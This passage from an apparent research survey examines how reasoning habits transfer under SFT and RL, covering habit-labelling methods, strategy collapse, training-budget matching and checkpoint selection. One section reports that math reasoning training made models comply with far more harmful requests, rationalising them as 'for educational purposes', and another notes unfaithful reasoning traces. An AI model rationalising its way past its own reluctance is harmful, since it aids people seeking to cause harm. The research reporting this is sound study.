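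A keyword count can also depend almost entirely on one word. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections detected in the output of DeepSeek-R1. A model could learn to write "wait" more often without checking anything, or check its work without using the word. This is a particular problem for far-OOD tests. A model answering a legal question might check its work by asking whether the defendant also intended the damage, and a list of keywords from mathematics would miss that check.

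*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to find reflection that has no obvious keywords, but reports that the model can also mislabel responses, especially long and complex ones.

The judge needs precise definitions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) tells its judge to label a step as backtracking only if the model abandons a failed line of reasoning. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), which uses the four habits as a baseline, has a broader definition that includes going back to explore an alternative. A model that reaches a correct answer and then solves the problem a second way has backtracked only under the broader definition.

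Researchers also need to compare the judge's labels with human ones, and simple agreement can be misleading when a habit is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge each find backtracking in 10% of traces and agree on 90% of them. If they labelled independently, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44.

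A judge can agree with humans much more on some labels than on others, so researchers should report agreement for each label. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of reasoning that leads to biased answers, compared a judge with human labels on about 100 traces. Kappa was 0.64–0.84 for some labels and 0.30–0.46 for others, and the researchers dropped two labels whose kappa was consistently below 0.3.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used an easier task, judging which of two responses showed a habit more clearly. The judge agreed with people 83% of the time on backtracking and 75% on planning, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 40 comparisons per habit, the difference between the two habits could easily be due to chance.

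For very large numbers of long traces, researchers can train a small model to label short segments. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, split traces into segments of 80 to 250 tokens, had language-model judges label 35,000 of them, and trained a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters to reproduce the labels. The judges agreed with each other on 86% of a separate set of segments, and the classifier's macro-F1 score against their consensus was 0.80. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a label and seldom applies it wrongly, and the macro version gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

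These figures measure agreement between machines, and both judges were DeepSeek models, so they may make the same mistakes. On the other hand, the classifier's training segments came from both domains in the study, puzzles and mathematics. A classifier trained only on puzzles might miss the same habit in mathematics, making it seem not to have transferred. For the same reason, a human check should include traces from every domain in the test.

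The results also depend on how researchers count a habit. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each habit at most once per response, so a response with one check counts the same as one with twelve. If researchers count every check instead, a model that only writes twice as much will seem to check twice as often. They can avoid both problems by reporting both the share of traces that contain the habit and its rate per thousand tokens.

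### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed a task that makes the model's strategy easy to see. The model receives the code of a function that changes strings of digits, along with an output, and must find several inputs that produce it. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. For the output 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work.

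A model can derive an input by writing that the two digits must differ by 2, choosing one digit and calculating the other. Or it can enumerate, guessing complete strings and testing each one, which is manageable for two digits but impractical for nine.

Pang and Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and held out 6 others for testing. The training problems had outputs of 4 to 6 digits and asked for two inputs. The held-out functions shared building blocks with the training functions, so the researchers treated problems of this size on the new functions as in-distribution. There were also four harder test sets:

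- **More Answers:** 3 to 6 inputs instead of 2;
- **Longer Outputs:** outputs of 6 to 10 digits;
- **Longer Outputs and More Answers:** both changes together;
- **Length Change:** new functions whose input and output differ in length.

The example prompt for Length Change has a nine-digit output and asks for three inputs, so this set seems to combine several changes.

A program checked each proposed input by running the function on it, and Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled the strategy in each trace. On in-distribution problems, the trained model scored about 91% and derived its answers in 85% of traces. That share fell below 50% on the three sets other than More Answers. Accuracy stayed above 80% on More Answers but fell to 6% on Length Change. In most failures, the model guessed strings until it ran out of space.

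Pang and Wang call this a collapse of the reasoning strategy. The model could derive answers, since it usually did so on the easier problems. The 6% score alone could equally have meant that the model attempted every derivation but made mistakes.

The judge agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 traces, so random errors are far too rare to explain the drop. But its instructions may make the drop look larger than it is. The judge is told to give a separate label to traces that get stuck in repetition, even those that began with a valid derivation, and Pang and Wang count all such traces as enumeration. A model that derives some digits and then gets stuck has not necessarily chosen the wrong strategy. Counting these traces as enumeration also makes the measure of the habit partly a measure of failure, because stuck traces rarely produce an answer. Reporting repetition as a third category would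 show how much it contributes to the drop.

### Problems with only one answer

To get the model to derive inputs again, Pang and Wang added training problems with exactly one correct input. For example, one function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each. Given the output 4821, the model can subtract 1 from each digit to get 3710 and reverse it to get 0173. These problems made up half the training problems.

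This changed the results on Length Change considerably (averages of three runs, with standard deviations):

| Training problems | Traces with derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers only | 48.3% ± 2.4 | 5.3% ± 1.0 |
| Half with one answer | 93.3% ± 1.8 | 21.7% ± 3.5 |

The improvement was unexpected because problems with one answer resemble the test less than the original training problems do. They are also not clearly harder, and adding them hardly changed in-distribution accuracy. To check other explanations, Pang and Wang tried a different set of functions and saw the effect again. Adding more functions with several answers did not reproduce it.

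The table also shows that a model can regain a habit and still score poorly. After training, the model derived its answers almost every time, but it was not good at carrying out the derivations and earned only about a fifth of the available credit.

### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the improvement by how much each step narrows the search. If 𝒴 is the set of possible answers and 𝒴* the set of correct ones, finding a correct answer takes:

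D = log₂(|𝒴| / |𝒴*|) bits

With a six-digit input and one correct answer, D is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Deriving one digit reduces ten possibilities to one, which gives about 3.3 bits, so deriving all six gives the full 20. Rejecting one complete guess leaves 999,999 possibilities and gives about 0.0000014 bits.

The connection with RL comes from the chance of success, p, at each point in a trace. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the credit for a step is the change in this chance:

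credit for step t = p after the step − p before it

Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 when the model derives a digit, falls to 0.3 after a mistake, and reaches 1 with a correct answer. If each step's credit is the change in that chance, the credits are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7. They add up to 0.8, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.2. GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same credit, but Pang and Wang show that, over a large group of rollouts, its average update points in the same direction as one based on these separate credits.

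On this account, problems with one answer favour derivation because guessing almost never solves them. In the terms of Cheng and colleagues' theorem about strategy selection, these problems add support for derivation but not for enumeration.

This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. The formula for credit applies to any task, and shows only that training reinforces steps that raise the chance of success. Credit also differs from information. Doubling the chance of success gives one bit of information whether the chance rises from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.5 to 1, but the credit is 0.001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

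Two further experiments give better evidence. Pang and Wang reduced the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 in one, and excluded certain digits from the answers in the other. Both changes make guessing less useful, and both made derivation more common on the harder tests. The half-and-half mixture still had the best accuracy overall.

When three quarters of the training problems had one answer, the model derived its answers even more often than with the equal mixture, but was less accurate. Pang and Wang examined 128 problems on which models trained with different mixtures disagreed. The model with more one-answer training made mistakes in carrying out the strategy in 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. In one case it solved the first few digits, wrote that it would find the rest in the same way, and gave two wrong answers.

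### When the model settles on a strategy

Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to test whether the model's internal activity at different points in its response predicts its strategy.

Some functions lead to enumeration more often than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the function. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the strategy labels among problems with the same function and test set. The probe still scored about 76% on the shuffled labels, so its score on the real labels had to beat that figure rather than 50%.

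For the model trained only on problems with several answers, the probe beat this baseline before the model had written any reasoning (p < 0.001). For the model with mixed training, the probe did so only after the model had analysed the function in its trace. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model starts with a strategy already chosen, while the second considers the problem before choosing one.

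The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Problems with the same function can still differ in difficulty, for example because one output is longer. The probe may be detecting features of the prompt that make enumeration likely later, even if the model has not yet selected an approach.

The study's evidence on far-OOD transfer is also limited. The average score on six mathematics tests was 35.1% for the base model, 35.9% after training on problems with several answers, and 39.8% after mixed training. But 87% of the 4.8-point gain from mixed training comes from nine additional correct answers on three small tests. Pang and Wang compared individual traces and found examples in which the model with mixed training followed the structure of a problem better, but examples can't show how often this happened.

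The main analysis uses a single base model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, so the researchers considered neither suitable. Using one model was reasonable for studying the collapse closely, but it doesn't show how common the collapse is.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues tracked habits across a larger change of domain. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics problems, and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems. The model had already seen mathematics in earlier training, so they were testing whether training on puzzles helped it use that knowledge.

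The classifier sorted each segment into one of nine kinds: planning, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesising, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising, and other text. Training began with SFT on correct puzzle solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a much stronger model. The researchers then used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, in two separate runs, one of which gave a bonus for unusual correct solutions. These are the results on OlymMATH-Hard:

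| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Hypothesising, per trace | Backtracking, per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After SFT | 2.7% | 23.0% | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29.0% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| After SFT and RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Reasoning habits from SFT on puzzles carried over to mathematics. Segments with a recognisable kind of reasoning rose from 2.8 to 19.6 per trace, and checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0. The habits may have come from learning to write long solutions rather than from anything particular to puzzles. Comparing this model with one trained by SFT on long traces from another domain would help to separate these explanations.

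Ordinary RL then reduced hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%, while pass@32 rose. On the training puzzles, both habits fell by 95–98% within 20 steps. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise the right approach to a puzzle, so trying alternatives wasted effort. On hard mathematics problems, where the first idea is often wrong, losing these habits could hurt performance.

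Other habits grew stronger. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking roughly doubled, from 3.2 segments to 6.6. So whether RL strengthened or weakened the model's reasoning habits depends on which habits you count.

False alarms are unlikely to explain the decline. The classifier found only 0.08 backtracking segments per trace after ordinary RL, so false alarms must be rare, unless SFT traces trigger more of them. But the classifier might miss backtracking if RL changed how the model words it. Human labels for traces from both stages would settle this.

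### Whether the restored habits explain the gain

The bonus was meant to preserve alternatives. It rewards correct solutions whose 100 least likely tokens under the SFT model have especially low probability. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising partly recovered, and pass@32 rose by another 7 points.

The rise over the whole recipe, from 16 to 36 problems out of 100, is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the base model's score is somewhat uncertain. Its pass@1 of 1.5% implies about 48 successful traces among 3,200, but a table comparing the longest unbroken runs of setting up, computing and checking in successful and unsuccessful traces lists no successful traces for the base model.

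The benefit of the bonus is less certain. Both RL models solved the same 20 problems, only the model with the bonus solved another 16, and only the model without it solved another 9. This difference could easily occur by chance (p ≈ 0.23).

The link between the restored habits and the additional successes is also weak. The model with the bonus was the only one to solve 16 of the problems, and it succeeded in 24 of its 512 attempts at them. Three of the 24 successful traces contained a pattern of recovering from a failed approach, compared with 8 of the 488 unsuccessful ones. Recovery was about eight times as common in successful traces, but the other 21 successes didn't include it. Maniparambil and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than as causal proof for individual problems.

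### Connecting a habit to an answer

Comparing successful and unsuccessful traces can also be misleading because models may backtrack more when a problem is hard. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of successes and attempts:

| | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
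| All problems | 27 of 70 (39%) | 89 of 130 (68%) |

Backtracking seems harmful when easy and hard problems are pooled, although it makes no difference on easy problems and is associated with more successes on hard ones. Researchers should therefore compare attempts at the same problem, or change the habit directly, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, estimated the contribution of habits in the training data using influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the trained model. The researchers removed individual sentences from SFT traces and recalculated the effect on the probability of correct answers. Passages showing a search for another method after a correct answer seemed to help in both mathematics and programming. This links a habit in the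 data to gains in both domains, but it doesn't show that the trained model used the habit in either.

All these methods analyse written text, and a written trace may not show the computation that produced the answer. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues lists this mismatch, known as unfaithfulness, among the main failures of reasoning models. A model can write a check after it has settled on an answer, or reject a wrong answer without writing that down.

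A researcher can test whether a written check affects the answer by changing the text before it. In a trace that solves 3x + 5 = 20, for example, they can replace x = 5 with x = 6 and let the model continue. If the model writes that 3 × 6 + 5 is 23, not 20, and returns to 5, the check probably affected the answer. If it marks x = 6 as correct but still gives 5 as its final answer, the answer came from a computation that the trace doesn't show.

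## Matching training budgets

When a study compares two training methods, the result can depend on what the researchers kept equal. An RL run can use the same problems as an SFT run and still train the model on eight times as much text. If the RL model then transfers better, the reason may be the method or the extra text.

### What can be held equal

| Held equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
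| Prompts | Which method gets more out of the same problems? |
| Correct rollouts | Which does better with the same number of correct solutions? |
| All rollouts | Which does better with the same number of attempts, right or wrong? |
| Tokens | Which does better with the same amount of text? |
| Gradient steps | Which does better with the same number of updates to the model? |
| Compute, including sampling | Which should a developer with a fixed budget use? |
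| Distance from the base model | Which brings more transfer for the same amount of change? |
| Trained-task score | Which carries more over once both have learned the trained task equally well? |

A gradient step is one update of the model's parameters, calculated from one batch of examples. Researchers usually measure the trained model's distance from the base model as KL divergence. They have to state which prompts they measured it on, because a model can change a lot on mathematics and little elsewhere.

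Researchers can set the first six quantities when they design the runs. They can match distance and trained-task score only by comparing saved checkpoints with the same value, as in *The Generalization Spectrum*.

Suppose an RL run and an SFT run each go once through 1,000 equations, with 100 equations per step. RL samples 8 rollouts per equation, and 30% are correct. SFT uses one correct solution per equation, written by a model twice the size of the one being trained, which needs three attempts on average to get a correct solution. Every response is 500 tokens long. As a rough rule, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6.

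| Measure | RL | SFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Gradient steps | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Correct rollouts | 2,400 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| All rollouts used in training | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Tokens used in training | 4 million | 0.5 million | 8 |
| Compute, including sampling (million operations per parameter of the trained model) | 32 | 9 | 3.6 |

A paper could accurately say that these runs used the same data for the same number of steps, even though their token counts differ. Eight passes through the SFT set would make the token counts equal, but the model would train on the same 1,000 solutions eight times instead of on 8,000 different ones.

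### Matching SFT to RL in three ways

To test how much this matters, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Its average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem reached 38.7 when the solutions came from the RL-trained model, and 34.9 when they came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model.

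They then built SFT sets that matched the RL run more closely:

| Matched quantity | Size of SFT set | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable prompts | About 10,000 | One correct solution to each problem that the model solved at least once during RL |
| Correct rollouts | About 39,600 | As many correct solutions to each problem as RL produced |
| All rollouts | About 138,300 | The same number of correct solutions, plus about 98,600 wrong ones |

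The set of 10,000 gave better results outside mathematics than the larger set with one solution per problem, perhaps because it left out problems too hard for the model. Matching the number of correct rollouts brought SFT to just below RL. Matching the total number of rollouts closed the gap when SFT used the RL-trained model's solutions, with an average of 43.7. With Qwen3-14B's solutions, the average was still only 36.7.

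Most of the steps in the wrong solutions may be sound. One language model judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample, and another did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

SFT on a mixture of 90% RL-model solutions and 10% Qwen3-14B solutions scored 44.4, 0.6 above RL, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. The evidence for this is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include variation between training runs, so the lead could be chance. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture led RL by only 0.1, and that mixture was 50:50, not 90:10.

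### More solutions or more compute

Training on a larger SFT set also takes more compute, so Hou and colleagues separate the effects of set size and compute in an appendix to the same paper. In one run, they trained the model for three passes through the 39,600 correct solutions, which takes about as much compute as one pass through the full set. In others, they kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of each problem's rollouts and trained for two, four or eight passes, respectively. Results outside mathematics got worse with fewer different solutions, so extra compute alone can't explain the benefit of the full set.

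These comparisons leave out the compute used for sampling. To build the set with one solution per problem, Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained model produced no usable solution for about 2,900 problems, which implies some 370,000 failed attempts, well over twice as many rollouts as in the whole RL run. The solutions in the set also came from a model already trained with RL, so the experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

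Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on more solutions to the rare methods those solutions contain. They used a language model to identify 138 methods in the training solutions, and the larger sets contained more of the rare ones. When they removed solutions with rare methods, the trained model's uses of such methods on MMLU-Pro fell from 550 to 455, and uses in correct responses fell from 108 to 40. The second fall is much steeper, so the removal mainly made responses with rare methods less likely to be correct. Most of the listed methods are mathematical techniques, such as completing the square, rather than reasoning habits.

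They support this explanation with a theorem about a one-layer model in which each question has K correct answers and each test prompt accepts only one of them. After RL, the error is of order 1/K³ for every answer. After SFT, the error is equally small for answers that make up at least 1/log K of the training data, but the chance of success is at most one half for those that make up 1/K or less. The RL result assumes that training uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, whereas a real run samples only a few. If a method has a 1% chance of appearing in a rollout, a group of eight rollouts will miss it 92% of the time.

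### How much of the gap is answer format

The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro in this evaluation. Most questions there have ten options, so random guessing would do about as well. The other scores show how much this test affects the averages:

| Test | Base model | RL | SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |
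| MMLU-Pro+ (a variant of MMLU-Pro) | 21.0 | 31.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| BBH | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| ACPBench | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| Average of the other eight | 42.6 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 41.2 |

Both SFT columns use one solution per problem. The 1.1% score is far below what guessing would give, so nearly all the answers must have been in a form the scorer couldn't read.

Ren and colleagues measured the same base model at 34.8% on MMLU-Pro, using a prompt that listed the options and asked for a letter in a box. Against that baseline, RL's 45.7% is a gain of about 11 points, rather than the reported 36.5. This correction is rough because the two evaluations used different prompts, but it suggests that most of the reported gain on this test came from the model giving a usable answer.

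MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ also account for nearly three quarters of the 5-point gap between RL and SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions. Without them, the gap is 1.6 points. Hou and colleagues publish only averages for the larger SFT sets, so readers can't tell whether the extra rollouts improved the model's reasoning or mainly taught it to present its answers properly. Scores on each test, with unreadable answers counted separately, would show which it was.

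### A dip before the gain

Ren and colleagues studied the length of SFT training. Their main data set had 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution by Qwen3-32B that included its long reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on it for eight epochs of 80 steps. The table gives averages of three runs, with scores in percent:

| Steps | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
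|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Mathematics training appears to harm instruction following if it stops after one epoch, but to help if it continues for eight. Ren and colleagues argue that Huan and colleagues' SFT runs may have looked harmful because they were too short. Scoring may also explain some of the difference, because Ren and colleagues removed the model's thinking before scoring IFEval.

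The dip probably has more to do with unfinished responses than with forgetting. The model had learned to start long reasoning before it learned to finish it. At step 20, its responses to IFEval averaged 28,300 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many of them must have been cut off.

The curve was similar when the model trained on programming solutions and when the learning rate stayed constant, so the dip doesn't depend on training on mathematics or on gradually lowering the rate. Some other models recovered less fully. InternLM2.5-20B-Base rose from 20.9% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval. Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 55.2% to 26.5% on IFEval and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end.

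Longer training can also do harm. Scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 epochs with a constant learning rate at twice the usual level, but not after 16 epochs with the usual, gradually falling rate.

The researchers also counted words and phrases that suggest particular habits. The full run of mathematics training raised the frequency of backtracking terms, such as "wait" and "reconsider", from 0.4 to 9.2 per thousand tokens in correct responses to GPQA-Diamond's science questions, and that of verification terms from 3.3 to 6.1. At step 40, accuracy was no better than before training, but backtracking terms were even more common than at the end of the run, at 14.7 per thousand tokens in correct responses and 25.7 in wrong ones.

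### Equal steps with different amounts of practice

To find out whether repetition or extra steps produced the recovery, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules of 640 steps each:

| Problems | Batch size | Epochs | Solutions processed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 163,840 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 20,480 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
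| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 20,480 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

The two schedules with a batch size of 32 used the same number of steps and solutions, but training on 2,560 problems eight times worked much better than training on 20,480 problems once. The schedule with the best scores used the same number of steps as the others but eight times as many solutions.

This seems to contradict Hou and colleagues, who found that different solutions worked better than repeated ones. But they kept the set of problems fixed and compared several solutions to each problem with repeats of fewer solutions. Even in their one-pass runs, the model saw most problems several times. Ren and colleagues' one-pass run showed each problem once, and its solutions were long traces from another model, which are probably harder to learn than solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model. Both results fit the idea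 that a model needs to see a problem several times, and learns more if the solution differs each time.

### What the solutions contain

Ren and colleagues also trained on three other data sets of the same size, for the same number of steps. One removed the long reasoning and kept only the final worked solution. Another used human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, from a collection called NuminaMath. The third replaced the problems with Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, with long reasoning by Qwen3-32B. Scores for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent:

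| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human-written | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

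The human-written solutions lowered every score, so a study that used only these would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

The Countdown result is the most relevant to reasoning habits. The game requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score and raised the programming score by 6 points. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures, such as backtracking and verification. This is plausible, but the model may also have benefited simply from learning to write more before it answers. The comparison with the reasoning-removed set doesn't rule that out, because those solutions contain far fewer tokens. Gandhi and colleagues' control, which uses meaningless filler of the same length, would help distinguish the two explanations.

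### Weaker models and harmful requests

The benefits depended strongly on the base model. With the main data set and the same schedule, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, although it gained nearly 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Its GPQA responses still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training. The model had picked up the wording of a check but not how to carry one out and move on. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it ran out of space.

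Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. InternLM2.5-20B-Base has more parameters than Qwen3-14B-Base, but Countdown training raised its MATH500 score by less than a point. InternLM started with a much lower score, and Ren and colleagues suggest that general procedures help only a model that already knows enough mathematics to use them.

The same training also made models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 harmful requests and counted the responses that a judge, GPT-4.1, rated as fully complying. For Qwen3-14B-Base:

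| Training data | Full compliance | Responses that rationalise the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

A typical rationalisation is that the information is "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned from mathematics to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own reluctance as another obstacle. A general increase in helpfulness is a less likely explanation, because the model trained without long reasoning scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, and complied with far fewer harmful ones. If Ren and colleagues are right, a reasoning habit did transfer, with a bad result. But the token counts differ here too, and the rationalisation figures come from a list of phrases.

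### SFT and GRPO under two matchings

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size and number of steps. They did not match the number of tokens or the compute, and they warn against treating the result as a general ranking.

Their published checkpoints make a second comparison possible, with trained-task score matched instead of steps. The closest SFT checkpoint on MATH500 is the one after 40 steps. Scores in percent, with averages of three runs for SFT:

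| Model | Steps | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 640 | 86.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| SFT, same number of steps | 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| SFT, similar MATH500 score | 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 |

SFT scores higher than GRPO on every test after the same number of steps, but GRPO scores higher on every test outside mathematics when the two have similar MATH500 scores. These figures favor SFT for a developer who can train for 640 steps and already has the solutions. Up to this level of mathematical skill, however, GRPO did less damage outside mathematics and produced more transfer.

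Neither comparison is entirely fair. At 40 steps the SFT model was still recovering from its dip, and the equal-step comparison leaves out the compute used by the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions. The GRPO run also seems weak. It reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with GRPO on the same base model in 140 steps.

### An early peak

The curves in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* have a very different shape. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on the card game from Chu and colleagues' study and tested it with the new values for face cards. OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy with the trained values kept rising. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, before the peak, so at least the last part of the rise in OOD accuracy did not come from learning the format.

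They then started RL from SFT checkpoints up to 1,600. RL restored some of the lost OOD accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not surpass the early peak. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40–80% of hands under the trained rule, so RL had a good mix of successes and failures to learn from. On this account, Chu and colleagues based their claim that RL generalises on a comparison with an SFT model that was already past its peak OOD accuracy.

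The researchers found a similar pattern with long reasoning traces and public benchmarks. These are results for Qwen-2.5-7B, in percent:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics average | OOD average | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, best OOD average | 59.7 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 27.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT, end | 62.5 | 51.1 | 65.7 | 26.4 | 52.1 |
| After RL on mathematics | 62.9 | 54.6 | 71.4 | 32.1 | 52.3 |

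After RL, the model's OOD average was lower than the best SFT checkpoint's, mainly because instruction following didn't recover. The model scored higher than that checkpoint on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but this lead is uncertain. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, so that test probably had only 70 questions, which would make RL's lead on it three questions. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, RL showed no clear advantage on these tests.

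### Why the curves differ

In the card game, the OOD test contradicts the card values the model practised, so learning them more firmly lowers the OOD score. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, nothing in the mathematics solutions contradicts the programming or science tests, so further training can improve both.

The solutions also differ in how much the model has to learn. A card-game answer is short and always has the same structure, so the model soon masters it and further practice mostly makes it more specialised. A long reasoning trace takes many more steps to learn, and training on it at first disrupts the model's normal answers. The two curves may therefore show different parts of a single course of training, in which performance dips, recovers, peaks and then declines. Ren and colleagues' most aggressive schedule did end in a decline.

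That doesn't fully explain the results on public benchmarks, where the other study also used long traces and still found a loss by the end of SFT. The starting model may matter, because if it already follows instructions well, its score can fall further. The best SFT checkpoint for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 61.4% on IFEval, while Ren and colleagues measured 41.1% for the pretrained model, so the two studies may have used different versions of the model or scored the test differently. Researchers could test whether the starting model matters by running both kinds through the same SFT schedule and scoring them the same way.

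### Choosing a checkpoint

With curves like these, the choice of checkpoint can determine which method scores higher. Researchers should therefore publish each method's trained-task and OOD scores at every saved checkpoint. They should save checkpoints often early in training, because the dip Ren and colleagues found was deepest at step 20 and mostly over by step 80.

Picking the checkpoint with the best OOD test score exaggerates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 40%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 43% on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because checkpoints tested on the same questions tend to share errors. The bias still favours SFT in the early-peak study, which compares the best of many SFT checkpoints with the end of an RL run. The same problem affects Hou and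 colleagues' choice of mixture.

Selecting a checkpoint by its score on the trained task's test set inflates the in-distribution result. In the card game, it would also pick a late checkpoint that had lost much of its out-of-distribution accuracy.

Researchers should select checkpoints on validation data that is separate from the final tests. New items from the trained task families can show whether the model has learned the task. To choose a checkpoint for transfer, researchers also need a few task families that appear in neither the training data nor the final tests. Both methods being compared should have the same selection rule and the same number of checkpoints to choose from.

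The final comparison should match the methods at least twice, once on resources and once on learning. If a developer has to pay for the data, the best resource measure to match is compute, including the compute used for sampling. For learning, a good choice is the trained-task score on validation items. If the methods rank in the same order both times, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of budget. If the order changes, as it does for SFT and GRPO above, researchers should report both results and state what each comparison tests. To match on compute, they must record every sampled attempt, including discarded ones, and the size of the model that produced it.

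## What else can produce or hide apparent transfer

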